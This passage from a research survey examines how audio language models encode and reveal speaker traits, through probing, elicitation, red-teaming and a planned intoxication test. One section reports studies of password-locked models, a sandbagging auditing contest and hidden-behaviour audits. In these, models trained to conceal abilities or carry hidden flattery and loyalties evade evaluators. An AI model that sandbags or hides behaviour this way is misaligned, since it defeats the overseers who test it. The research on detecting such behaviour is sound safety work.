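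The researchers tried to make Qwen2-Audio more sensitive to delivery by retraining its projector to emphasize style and suppress content, but the leakage ratio hardly changed. They conclude that a linear projector can't separate the two. However, retraining had little room to help, because the probe already reached 79% accuracy on the original projector's output. They attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better answers to its training to produce speech. This is plausible, though the two models also differ in their projectors and in other parts of their training.

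### Early layers and attempts to restore their use

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, reached a different result for Qwen2.5-Omni's later layers. They probed the language models inside Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio for the speaker's age (child or adult), gender and six emotions. In both, accuracy was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and ended near chance. Accuracy for what the speaker wanted, such as switching a light on or off, followed the opposite pattern, rising sharply at layer 7. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models suppress information about the speaker as they begin to process meaning.

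Koduru and colleagues' probe still identified style at Qwen2.5-Omni's last layer 74% of the time. Whispering and laughing are easier to detect than most emotions, but this doesn't explain why gender should disappear, whereas the size of the training sets might. Yang and colleagues used only 100 clips per label, which is very few for a probe with thousands of weights, so accuracy near chance is weak evidence that the information is gone.

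Their own fine-tuning suggests that some of it remained. The fine-tuning trained layers 0 to 14 on 9,000 synthetic recordings to get the models to use what they encoded. Each sentence appeared in two contrasting voices, and GPT-4.1 wrote a suitable reply for each voice. The table shows how often the models' replies suited the speaker.

| Model | Age | Gender | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.5% | 15.0% | 31.3% |
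| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned | 97.3% | 96.5% | 74.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 49.8% | 12.5% | 37.3% |
| Kimi-Audio, fine-tuned | 97.0% | 96.5% | 80.5% |

The original age scores are close to 50% because a model that treats everyone as an adult is right about half the time. On 70 requests that are riskier for a child, such as how to fix a lamp, Qwen2.5-Omni responded appropriately to a child's voice in 7% of cases before fine-tuning and 97% afterwards.

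Training only layers 20 to 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni also made its replies much more suitable for the speaker's age and gender. Those layers receive only layer 19's output, so the information was still present there, well past the drop at layer 7. The same training did not improve Kimi-Audio's replies.

The fine-tuned models may partly have learned to recognize individual voices, because the age recordings used 11 child voices and 11 adult ones, apparently the same in training and testing. The researchers also tested gender recognition on voices from two other speech generators. Qwen2.5-Omni's score stayed at 90% or above, but Kimi-Audio's fell from 96.5% to 75% on one and 68.5% on the other. The fine-tuning took about 70 minutes on two graphics processors. A developer could use the same method to protect children or to adjust a sales pitch to the customer's age.

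Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, found a large gap for pitch as well. In Google's Gemma-4 12B, a probe at layer 4 identified the higher-pitched of two stretches of speech 97.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, about chance. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers gave it the start and end of each stretch, while the model had to find them itself.

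They then trained small sets of extra weights in the middle layers of Gemma and the early layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. Across 11 probed tasks, the models' answers improved by about 27 percentage points on average, but probe accuracy at the last layer rose by only 7 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen2.5-Omni. This suggests that much of the benefit came from better use of information the models already encoded. The extra weights did more than teach the format of the questions, since about 70% of the improvement on questions about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion, remained when the weights acted only on the audio, not the text. But with almost 104,000 training examples, the models could also have learned a good deal that was new.

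### Sex, accent and age

Some speaker traits are easier to read from a model's internal states than others. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) probed every layer of three speech encoders, using English recordings by volunteers who had reported their own details. No speaker appeared in both the training and test recordings. The table shows each encoder's macro-F1 at its best layer.

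| Trait | Classes | Whisper | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Accent | 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Age | 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The age classes are decades, from the teens to the fifties. A probe gets no credit for placing a 39-year-old in the forties, so the scores understate how accessible age is. The researchers also included the silent padding at the end of short clips when averaging the vectors, which could have lowered every score. The best layer varied by trait. In Whisper, it was layer 9 for sex or gender, layer 13 for age and layer 17 for accent.

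Accent probes are especially likely to learn to recognise speakers instead of accents if the data contain few speakers. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a collection with only one Welsh speaker and one New Zealander, so the probes for those accents may have learned to recognise those two people. Random splits can create the same problem because they can put the same speaker in both the training and test data. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), which probes many speech recognisers for gender and accent, warns that its random splits may have raised its scores for the early layers.

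### Known voices and new ones

Gemma-4 12B has no separate audio encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and converts each into a vector with a single linear step, and the language model does all further processing. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) probed all of the model's layers using 4,620 recordings of read American English. At layer 6, the probe identified the speaker correctly 99.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 1.6% by layer 24 and was close to guessing at the last layer.

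The probe that scored 99.7% had one output for each of several hundred speakers and had been trained on other recordings of every one of them, so the result doesn't show that Gemma can recognise anyone it hears. Given a stranger's voice, the probe would have to pick one of the speakers it was trained on, and it might not pick the same one for another recording of that stranger.

Testing whether a model can recognise new people requires a speaker-verification test, in which the evaluator compares the vectors of two recordings by people absent from the training data. Rahul and colleagues did not run this test, and they say their result applies only to known speakers.

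For other traits they did keep speakers apart. Gender classification reached a macro-F1 of 0.998 at layer 8. Dialect classification, across eight American regions, reached only 0.25, though always choosing the most common region would score 0.035. They report that gender was still almost perfectly accessible at the last layer, but this conflicts with their summary, in which the score falls below 95% of its peak after layer 33. Peng and colleagues, using other recordings, found that a probe at Gemma's last layer was right about gender only 56.6% of the time. It is therefore safer to read the near-perfect figure as describing the early and middle layers.

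### A weak signal of frustration

Luo, Lu and Salam's frustration study also probed two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio. ByteDance's Doubao speech generator produced all the speech, reading each task in one of 55 preset voices, once with an instruction to sound calm and once with an instruction to sound strongly frustrated. Even so, the frustrated versions were typically less than half a semitone higher than the calm ones and about as loud.

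Luo and colleagues measured paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the probe gives the frustrated version a higher frustration score than the calm one. Random guessing would score 50%. The frustrated version was shorter in 234 of the 353 pairs, so a probe that always chose the shorter clip would score 66%. To keep clip length from inflating the score, they calculated accuracy separately for pairs in which the frustrated version was shorter and pairs in which it was longer, then averaged the two.

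| What the probe received | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, middle layer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Last stage before the language model | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Language model, audio positions, middle layer | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Language model, audio positions, last layer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Language model, answer position, last layer | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 18 simple acoustic features | 0.67 | 0.67 |

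The answer position is where the model begins its reply. The figures for Qwen2.5-Omni's language model are low but clearly above what guessing would give, while those for MiMo-Audio's could be due to chance. MiMo-Audio lost most of the signal when it compressed the sound into discrete tokens, a risk already described in the survey of audio language models.

Eighteen measurements of pitch, loudness, pace and similar features distinguished the voices as well as the best encoder vectors did. The encoders preserved this difference but did not make it easier to detect. Luo and colleagues then removed everything in the vectors that a linear formula could predict from the 18 features and the clip's length, and trained new probes on what was left. In the middle layer of the language model, accuracy rose to 0.66 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.59 for MiMo-Audio, perhaps because this step also removed irrelevant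 differences between the clips. The language models' vectors therefore contained information about the voice beyond those features.

The probes may be detecting something other than frustration. They could have learned how this speech generator changes its output when told to sound frustrated, and the same 55 voices appeared in training and testing. People also found the difference hard to hear. They were 65.3% accurate when judging one excerpt at a time, which is harder than comparing two. By the usual formula, equally sensitive listeners would be right in about 72% of pairs, so a probe score of 0.67 isn't evidence that the model detects the difference better than people do.

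### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can score well because the vectors represent the trait, or because it has learned the task from other information in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference in written language. Alongside the real task, such as labelling nouns and verbs, they gave every word a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, gives the resulting measure:

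selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, its 90% means little.

For voices, the evaluator could assign each speaker at random to group A or group B. If a probe then sorts new recordings of the same people into these groups with 95% accuracy, it has learned which group each person is in, and it could have learned each person's accent label the same way. If no speaker appears in both the training and test data, the probe can't do better than guessing on the random groups, which is another reason to require a speaker-disjoint split.

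Rahul and colleagues used a weaker control, shuffling the labels across all the recordings and retraining the probe. No probe can predict a shuffled label for a new recording, however much it memorises, so a score near chance confirms that the scoring works but doesn't show how much the probe could learn by itself.

Researchers also disagree about Hewitt and Liang's version. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike any real language task because its best solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on random labels and so appeared to be the least selective, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper points out that the vectors may contain the information needed for the random task. This would certainly happen with voices. A high score on random groups of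 speakers shows that the vectors identify people, but they may also represent accent.

Another control compares the trained model with an untrained copy that has random weights. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) applied this control to four audio language models, using recordings in which people spoke the same or nearly the same words with different intonation or emotion. For three of the models, probes on the vectors entering the language model identified the emotion with 69% to 92% accuracy, 28 to 35 percentage points better than with an untrained encoder. Probes must therefore have reached at least 34% accuracy with the untrained encoders, and in some cases much more, with only four emotions to choose from. Even an untrained network passes on some information about loudness and pitch. In the fourth model, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, the trained encoder did worse than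 the untrained one on one emotion dataset, so in that case the information about emotion was probably missing from the vectors rather than unused.

### Changing the vectors

None of these controls shows that a model uses the information a probe finds. To test this, researchers change the vectors while the model is running and see whether its answer changes.

Peng and Nuchged tried two such interventions at the position where the model forms its answer. In the first, they subtracted the average vector for statements from the average for spoken questions and added the difference to the model's state. In the second, they replaced the state with one from another recording of the same speaker saying nearly the same words with the opposite intonation. They ran similar tests on emotion. Every intervention moved the answers in the predicted direction.

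The model's answer can therefore depend on this part of its internal state. But the changes pushed the model towards one answer, regardless of which was right, and didn't make it better at distinguishing questions from statements. An intervention also shows the effect of a signal that researchers have strengthened, perhaps far beyond anything in ordinary speech.

*Beyond Text Following* (2026) used the replacement method on audio language models, which often followed a written text when it contradicted the recording. Copying in the state at the answer position from a run without that conflict restored the answer supported by the sound. Copying states from the audio or the instructions had no effect, as expected, because these were the same in both runs. The experiment shows that the difference between the runs lies close to the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model still had the right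 answer during the conflict, because the copied state came from a run that was already about to give it.

### Why shifting a probe's result did not reduce unfairness

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. If an encoder represents a speaker's group, an obvious remedy is to shift the vectors of the group with more errors towards those of the group with fewer. Bourrel and colleagues tested this by adding a fixed vector at one layer, such as the average vector for English speakers minus the average for Spanish speakers. They checked whether a probe at later layers classified the speakers differently and whether the recogniser got more words right.

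| Recogniser and shift | Put in the target group by the next probe | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.8% → 36.9% |
| Whisper, male to female | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.8% → 12.6% |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.6% → 27.2% |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English | 2.8% → 47.2% | 12.0% → 11.3% |

In wav2vec 2.0, the shift changed the probe's classification of almost every man, yet the recogniser made slightly more mistakes. Most of the change had disappeared by the last layer, so later layers may have undone it. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Whisper the shift lasted to the end and errors still fell by only about 0.2 points. The largest improvement, for Spanish speakers, came from the shift that changed the probe's classifications least. That improvement closed less than a tenth of the gap with English speakers and was measured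 on 36 clips.

A probe finds a direction in which two groups differ, but the recogniser's mistakes may have another cause, such as recording quality, pace or sentence difficulty, which can also vary between groups. Shifting the internal states by a fixed amount along that direction doesn't restore a sound that was encoded incorrectly, and it can damage information about the words. In one example, the altered recogniser ran "Berlin work" together as "Berlinwork".

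Even the small improvements are uncertain. Bourrel and colleagues chose 22 settings for closer study after a wider search, and in nine of them the estimated range for the change included only reductions in errors. They didn't systematically compare their shifts with random ones of the same size, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to the speaker's group. The method also requires each speaker's group in advance, so a service that used it would have to ask for sensitive information or infer it from the voice.

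Developers who want to protect privacy could alter the model's internal vectors until a probe no longer detected a speaker's accent, but another classifier might still detect it, and the model's replies might still depend on it. To check, they would need to train new probes on the altered vectors and repeat the tests of the model's behaviour with matched voices.

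## Comparing red-teaming, elicitation and probing

Qwen2-Audio almost never mentions that a speaker is whispering when asked to describe the tone, yet a probe on its vectors identifies speaking style about four times in five. A red-teamer might conclude that the model can't detect speaking style, while someone training a probe would conclude that it can. The methods can give different results for the same model because red-teaming tests what the model says and probing tests what its vectors encode.

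| | Red-teaming | Elicitation | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers best | Does the model disclose or use the trait unasked? | Can the model report the trait? | Does the model encode the trait? |
| Access | A working model, ideally without safety training | A working model; for fine-tuning, its weights or a training service | The weights |
| Labelled recordings | None to notice a behaviour, some to check it | From a few to several hundred | Usually hundreds or more |
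| Main cost | Testers' time | Labelling and repeated attempts | Labelling |
| Typical false alarm | A lucky guess | Training that teaches the ability | A probe that recognises the microphone or the person |
| Typical miss | Quiet use, or a subject nobody tries | A refusal or a poor prompt | Too few examples or the wrong layer |

Even if all three find nothing, the trait may still be in the signal, where a dedicated classifier could detect it.

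The choice of method often depends on access to the model. Outsiders can't probe GPT-4o because OpenAI keeps its weights private, and only OpenAI and the outside testers it worked with could try GPT-Live before its safety training. Anyone can try different prompts on a released model, although the provider's terms may forbid the question. OpenAI prohibits inferring identity or emotion from a voice but exempts good-faith safety testing, according to He and colleagues.

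OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4o took more than 100 people and almost four months. Computing takes little time by comparison. In *SpeechDx*, Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 speech and audio encoders on recordings for 27 tasks, mostly clinical. This took about 288 hours of GPU time, and training the probes took about another 20 hours. Labelling usually takes more work than computing, as it did for the Reddit photos given to GPT-4V.

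The three methods also produce different false positives and misses. A red-teamer who hears a model call someone wealthy can't tell a real inference from a stereotype, and HearSay's income scores had the same problem. Fine-tuning can teach a model an inference it was only meant to reveal, as it probably did with wrist size in AudioPrivacy, and a probe for illness can learn to recognise a hospital's microphone instead. Red-teamers can also miss small changes in advice, refusals hid much of what GPT-4o could detect in audio, and probes trained on too few clips missed information that models used after fine-tuning.

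### What a negative result is worth

Suppose testers hold 100 independent conversations with a voice model and it never remarks on anyone's health. If the true rate of such remarks is p per conversation, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3%. For n independent conversations without such a remark, the limit is roughly 3/n, because it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

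Even with a limit of 3%, a service with a million conversations a day could produce up to 30,000 such remarks daily. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 conversations with no such remarks.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that testers catch every remark. If the model's reaction depends mainly on the voice, 100 conversations with ten people provide little more information than ten trials, which give a limit of about 26%. If testers notice only half of the remarks, the limit doubles.

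More importantly, the limit applies only to inferences that the trials could have triggered. For example, a hundred conversations with healthy testers do not test how the model responds to a cough.

Failed elicitation doesn't give a limit of this kind, because the prompts an evaluator tries are not a random sample of all possible prompts. Better wording nearly quadrupled GPT-4V's accuracy on the Reddit photos, which an evaluator could not have predicted from the first result. For a probe, the evaluator can at least run a positive control by training another probe on the same number of recordings for a trait the model is known to encode, such as gender. If the control probe also fails, the original negative result is very weak evidence that the model doesn't encode the trait being tested.

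### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether the method was too weak or the model lacked the ability. They can avoid this problem by testing the method on a model in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The team then tried to recover the ability without the password.

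A little fine-tuning usually recovered hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often restored most of it. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Labels such as "ill" or "healthy" are also short, so an evaluator testing for a hidden ability to detect colds would probably need hundreds of recordings.

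When many of the demonstrations were wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used. This is a concern for health traits, because many recordings are labelled only with the speaker's own report of being ill.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to find those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes for deception, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three ordinary ones.

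The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, and classified two of the five models correctly. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been concealing something. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to estimate how often such methods succeed.

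Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task could also unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. In the contest, however, demonstrations from tasks on which a model already performed normally did not restore its performance on the others. Evaluators therefore can't count on training a model on a known ability to bring out an unknown one.

Prompting has become a less reliable way to elicit hidden knowledge from models built to resist it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained by the team that largely kept its knowledge hidden despite repeated prompting and fine-tuning on unrelated conversations.

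All these experiments used text models with abilities that someone had hidden deliberately. If a voice model has never had to name an illness, nobody has hidden its ability to do so, which could make that ability easier to bring out. But the model's encoder may have discarded the relevant sound, and no prompt can restore that.

### Looking for abilities nobody has listed

Elicitation and probing normally start from a named trait. The most systematic way to look for other traits is to train a classifier for every labelled column in a large health or demographic dataset, whether or not anyone expects the trait to be audible.

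In *HPP-Voice*, Krongauz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) recorded Hebrew speakers counting aloud for 30 seconds and tested whether classifiers could predict 15 labels, including asthma, anxiety, thyroid disorders and smoking, from vectors produced by 14 speech models. The classifiers could identify the speaker's sex almost perfectly from the vectors, so the researchers analysed the 2,150 women and 1,993 men separately. They also gave every classifier the speaker's age and checked whether adding the voice improved on predictions from age alone.

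It added little. For sleep apnoea in men, which the researchers had mostly measured with overnight monitoring, the best AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.57 for age alone. The AUC for insomnia in men reached 0.65, but only about 1.2% of the men (roughly 24 people) reported it, so the margin of error is about 0.12 either way.

Searching this widely also produces false alarms. Fifteen labels, 14 models and two sexes make 420 comparisons, and about 21 would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if no voice revealed anything. Krongauz and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its rank, and accepts that result and all those before it. Under suitable conditions, on average no more than 5% of the accepted results should be false.

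But the p-values came from repeating the analysis 20 times on the same people. A difference that holds across those repeats may still disappear with new speakers, so any discovery needs to be confirmed on a separate group.

Faults in the datasets also affect the search's results. Bhalla and colleagues had to replace the official train-test split of one COVID-19 dataset because the same speakers appeared in both parts. They also trained a probe on one illness and tested it on another, which could reveal a general ability to detect illness, but no encoder generalised reliably across the conditions.

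Privacy protections can also make a dataset harder to use. The Bridge2AI-Voice dataset, which Zhang and colleagues used for stages of Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, provides spectrograms and other derived features instead of recordings, so an evaluator can't simply play them to a voice assistant. Datasets also lack labels for traits that nobody thought to record.

A model can suggest traits that people haven't considered. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used one language model to generate tasks, write the code to score them, and test another model or itself. A filter discarded tasks too similar to earlier ones. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though it was slightly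 too generous.

About 20% of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of abilities to find. However, all the tasks used text. A model could easily propose testing whether voices reveal left-handedness, but someone would still have to record left-handed people. Generated speech can't replace those recordings, because the generator has no information about how left-handed people sound, if they sound different at all.

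*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one model can discover another's hidden behaviour. The researchers built 56 target language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An investigating model questioned each target and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% when another model generated many varied openings for the target to continue.

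Tools that examined the target's internal states helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so the 58% figure doesn't predict results for voice models. In a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten guesses was right, so each would need its own test.

Another approach, which needs no list of traits, applies a sparse autoencoder to the model's vectors. This small network learns a large set of features and approximates each vector x from a few of them. It computes feature strengths f = σ(Wx + b), where σ sets most of them to zero, and combines the features that remain. The evaluator then plays back the moments when a feature is active and tries to work out what they have in common.

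In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper and HuBERT, with 6,144 features per layer. Some features responded to laughter, sighs or sneezes. To label others, the researchers gave a captioning model the sounds that activated them, and it identified ringing alarms, beeping and birdsong that the dataset's labels didn't mention. The captioning model was much less useful for speech, describing a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

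Lasting traits are also harder to find this way than brief sounds. Removing accent information required suppressing about 2,000 features, so there was no single accent feature to find. At HuBERT's last layer, only about half of the features reappeared after retraining from a different random seed. The method could draw an evaluator's attention to a sneeze, but the evaluator would still need a separate test of whether the model infers illness from sneezes.

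The easiest option is to prompt the model with "describe this speaker" and see what the description includes. An evaluator could collect descriptions of thousands of recordings from a well-labelled dataset and look for words that appear more often with particular labels. If "tired" appears more often for people with anaemia, that link is worth investigating. Shuffling the descriptions among the recordings shows how many such links arise by chance.

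Existing results suggest this would miss a lot. In VoxParity, Gemini 3.7 Flash often described callers too mildly even when it could pick the right description from a list. Requiring ten observations about each speaker would reveal more of what the model can infer, but many of the observations would be guesses.

Developers can also search real conversations for unrequested remarks about the user. A program could flag replies that mention a user's age, health or mood, and a reviewer could check whether the user had brought up the subject. OpenAI says its monitoring of GPT-Live lets it measure how common a problem is, but it has not published how often GPT-Live makes such remarks.

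Reviewing conversation records is the only method here that measures how often models disclose their inferences in ordinary use. It can't detect a model that treats people differently without disclosing what it has inferred, and removing personal details from the records may delete the remarks the reviewer is looking for. It also requires people or programs to examine private conversations. Without this review, however, the public may be the first to notice what a model can infer, as happened with o3's ability to work out where photos were taken.

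### A worked example: detecting intoxication

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a voice assistant can tell that a user is drunk. There is reason to expect some success. The review *Voice Stress Analysis* reports that alcohol makes speech slower and less precise, with more errors and interjections, though findings on pitch are mixed. One study it covers analysed recordings of the captain of the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. He spoke more slowly and made more errors an hour before and after the accident than he had 33 hours before it.

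Published accuracy figures need careful interpretation. One experiment recorded people reading tongue twisters before drinking and every hour for up to seven hours afterwards. The Independent's *Smartphones ‘may be able to detect how drunk a person is’* reports 98% accuracy. According to ZME Science's *Smartphones and smart speakers can tell when you've been drinking*, there were only 18 participants. The sober recording always came first, so practice and tiredness could have contributed to the result. PsyPost's *Scientists develop method to identify drunk individuals by analyzing their voice* (2024) adds that the participants cooperated, whereas drunk people often try to hide that they are drunk.

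*Detection of acute 3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA) effects across protocols* has a better design. Over four sessions, 31 healthy adults received a low dose of MDMA, a higher dose, the hormone oxytocin and a placebo, in random order. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which treatment was given in each session. Each person's results could be compared across all four treatments, and the random order kept practice from favouring one of them.

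For alcohol, the evaluator could recruit 160 volunteers for two sessions each, one with alcohol and one with a placebo drink, in random order. *Beyond breathalyzers* (Amato, Cesarini and colleagues, 2025) studied intoxication in a similar number of people, the 162 speakers in the Alcohol Language Corpus. Everyone would make the same requests, such as asking for driving directions, into the same microphone at the same time of day. Breath tests would supply the labels. Many volunteers will notice the alcohol, so the blinding can't be perfect.

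An ethics committee would need to approve the plan, and the volunteers would need medical screening and a safe way home. They should consent while sober, and consent separately to drinking, to having their recordings sent to an outside company, and to having them shared with other researchers. They should also be able to withdraw after hearing the recordings of themselves drunk.

The controls have to cover both words and voice. Drunk speakers make mistakes even when reading, so the transcript-only control needs transcripts that preserve those mistakes. The evaluator should also play the model recordings of sober people who are tired and of people with dysarthria, a speech disorder that can cause slurring. SpeechDx includes two suitable collections. A model that labels these speakers drunk is detecting slurring rather than drunkenness, and the label could cause them trouble.

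The study would use 60 volunteers' recordings for development and reserve the other 100 people's recordings for the final tests.

1. Human listeners and a simple acoustic classifier judge the recordings, to establish that the drunkenness is audible.
2. The model hears the ordinary requests, with no question about drinking. Red-teamers read the replies for remarks, warnings and changes in advice. Each sober recording goes in twice, to show how much the replies vary anyway.
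3. The evaluator asks the model to rate how drunk each speaker sounds from 0 to 100, and counts refusals.
4. If that fails, the evaluator tries up to 20 other prompts on the development recordings and takes the best one to the final test.
5. If the model still fails and its weights are available, a probe checks whether it encodes the difference.
6. One fine-tuning run follows only if the result would affect a decision, such as whether to release the weights.

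For the ratings, the model passes if it gives the drunk recording the higher score for at least 63 of the 100 people, with ties counting against it. A model that guessed would pass about 0.6% of the time, so even eight separate analyses would produce a false alarm in less than 5% of evaluations. A model that ranks 75% of such pairs correctly would almost certainly pass, but one that ranks 65% correctly would pass only about 70% of the time, so a fail doesn't rule out a weak ability.

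The evaluator stops searching for the ability once the model passes or the planned attempts run out. The search can end at a pass because its purpose is to find out whether the model can detect drunkenness, not how well it could learn to. Fixing the number of attempts beforehand also stops the evaluator from continuing until something succeeds by luck. If the model makes no unrequested remark about drunkenness to any of the 100 drunk volunteers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such remarks is about 3%, for similar people making the same requests.

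The published results should include every step, with margins of error, refusal rates, failed attempts, and the model's version and test date. He and colleagues complain that developers of closed models often test for such risks but don't release the tests. The scripts, scoring code and standard prompts can be public. The recordings should go only to approved researchers, for uses the volunteers have agreed to, as with HPP-Voice. Any especially effective prompt should go to the developer first.

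### Whether the test creates the tool

Asking a model to rate recordings produces a score, while probing and fine-tuning also produce a detector. A simple probe for an open model is a list of a few thousand numbers that anyone with the same model could use. Evaluators should therefore withhold or delete trained probes and fine-tuned versions, though a description of the method may still help someone rebuild them.

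Testing whether a general assistant can detect drunkenness from speech adds little risk because detectors already exist. Medical Xpress (2023) describes one from La Trobe University in Australia, proposed for pubs and clubs, that judges from 12 seconds of speech whether someone is over the legal limit. The test would give a bar owner little that is new, but it would tell the assistant's users something they can't easily find out for themselves, which favours running it.

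Pregnancy is a harder case. *Effect of sex hormones on human voice physiology* describes nasal congestion, drier vocal folds and changes in breathing, with voice changes especially in the third trimester, when a pregnancy is usually visible. Inferring a pregnancy would do more harm early on, perhaps when an employer interviews someone by telephone, but the voice probably gives the least evidence then. Collecting early evidence would also mean recording women who may not have told anyone they are pregnant, some of whom will miscarry.

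An evaluator can't assign pregnancy at random, and comparing pregnant women with others mixes the effects of pregnancy with ordinary differences between voices. BabyYumYum's *Surprising Study Reveals Pregnancy Temporarily Lowers a Woman’s Voice* describes researchers instead using archived interviews with the same women before, during and after their first pregnancy. Those women had spoken in public, but not to help anyone detect pregnancy. New volunteers would have to make recordings over many months, ideally in a way that accounts for the menstrual cycle. To track that cycle, the 16 participants in *Longitudinal Changes in Pitch-Related Acoustic Characteristics of the Voice* (Kaufman, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) recorded themselves every day for a full cycle and took a urine test each morning to identify ovulation.

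An evaluator can learn a lot without building such a dataset. Volunteers who aren't pregnant could record themselves with a blocked nose or after climbing stairs, to test whether the model can detect congestion and breathlessness. If it can, the developer has enough reason to block guesses about pregnancy. The evaluator can then test the block by playing ordinary voices to the model and asking whether each speaker is pregnant. This test doesn't need pregnancy labels, because any guess counts as a failure, even a correct one.
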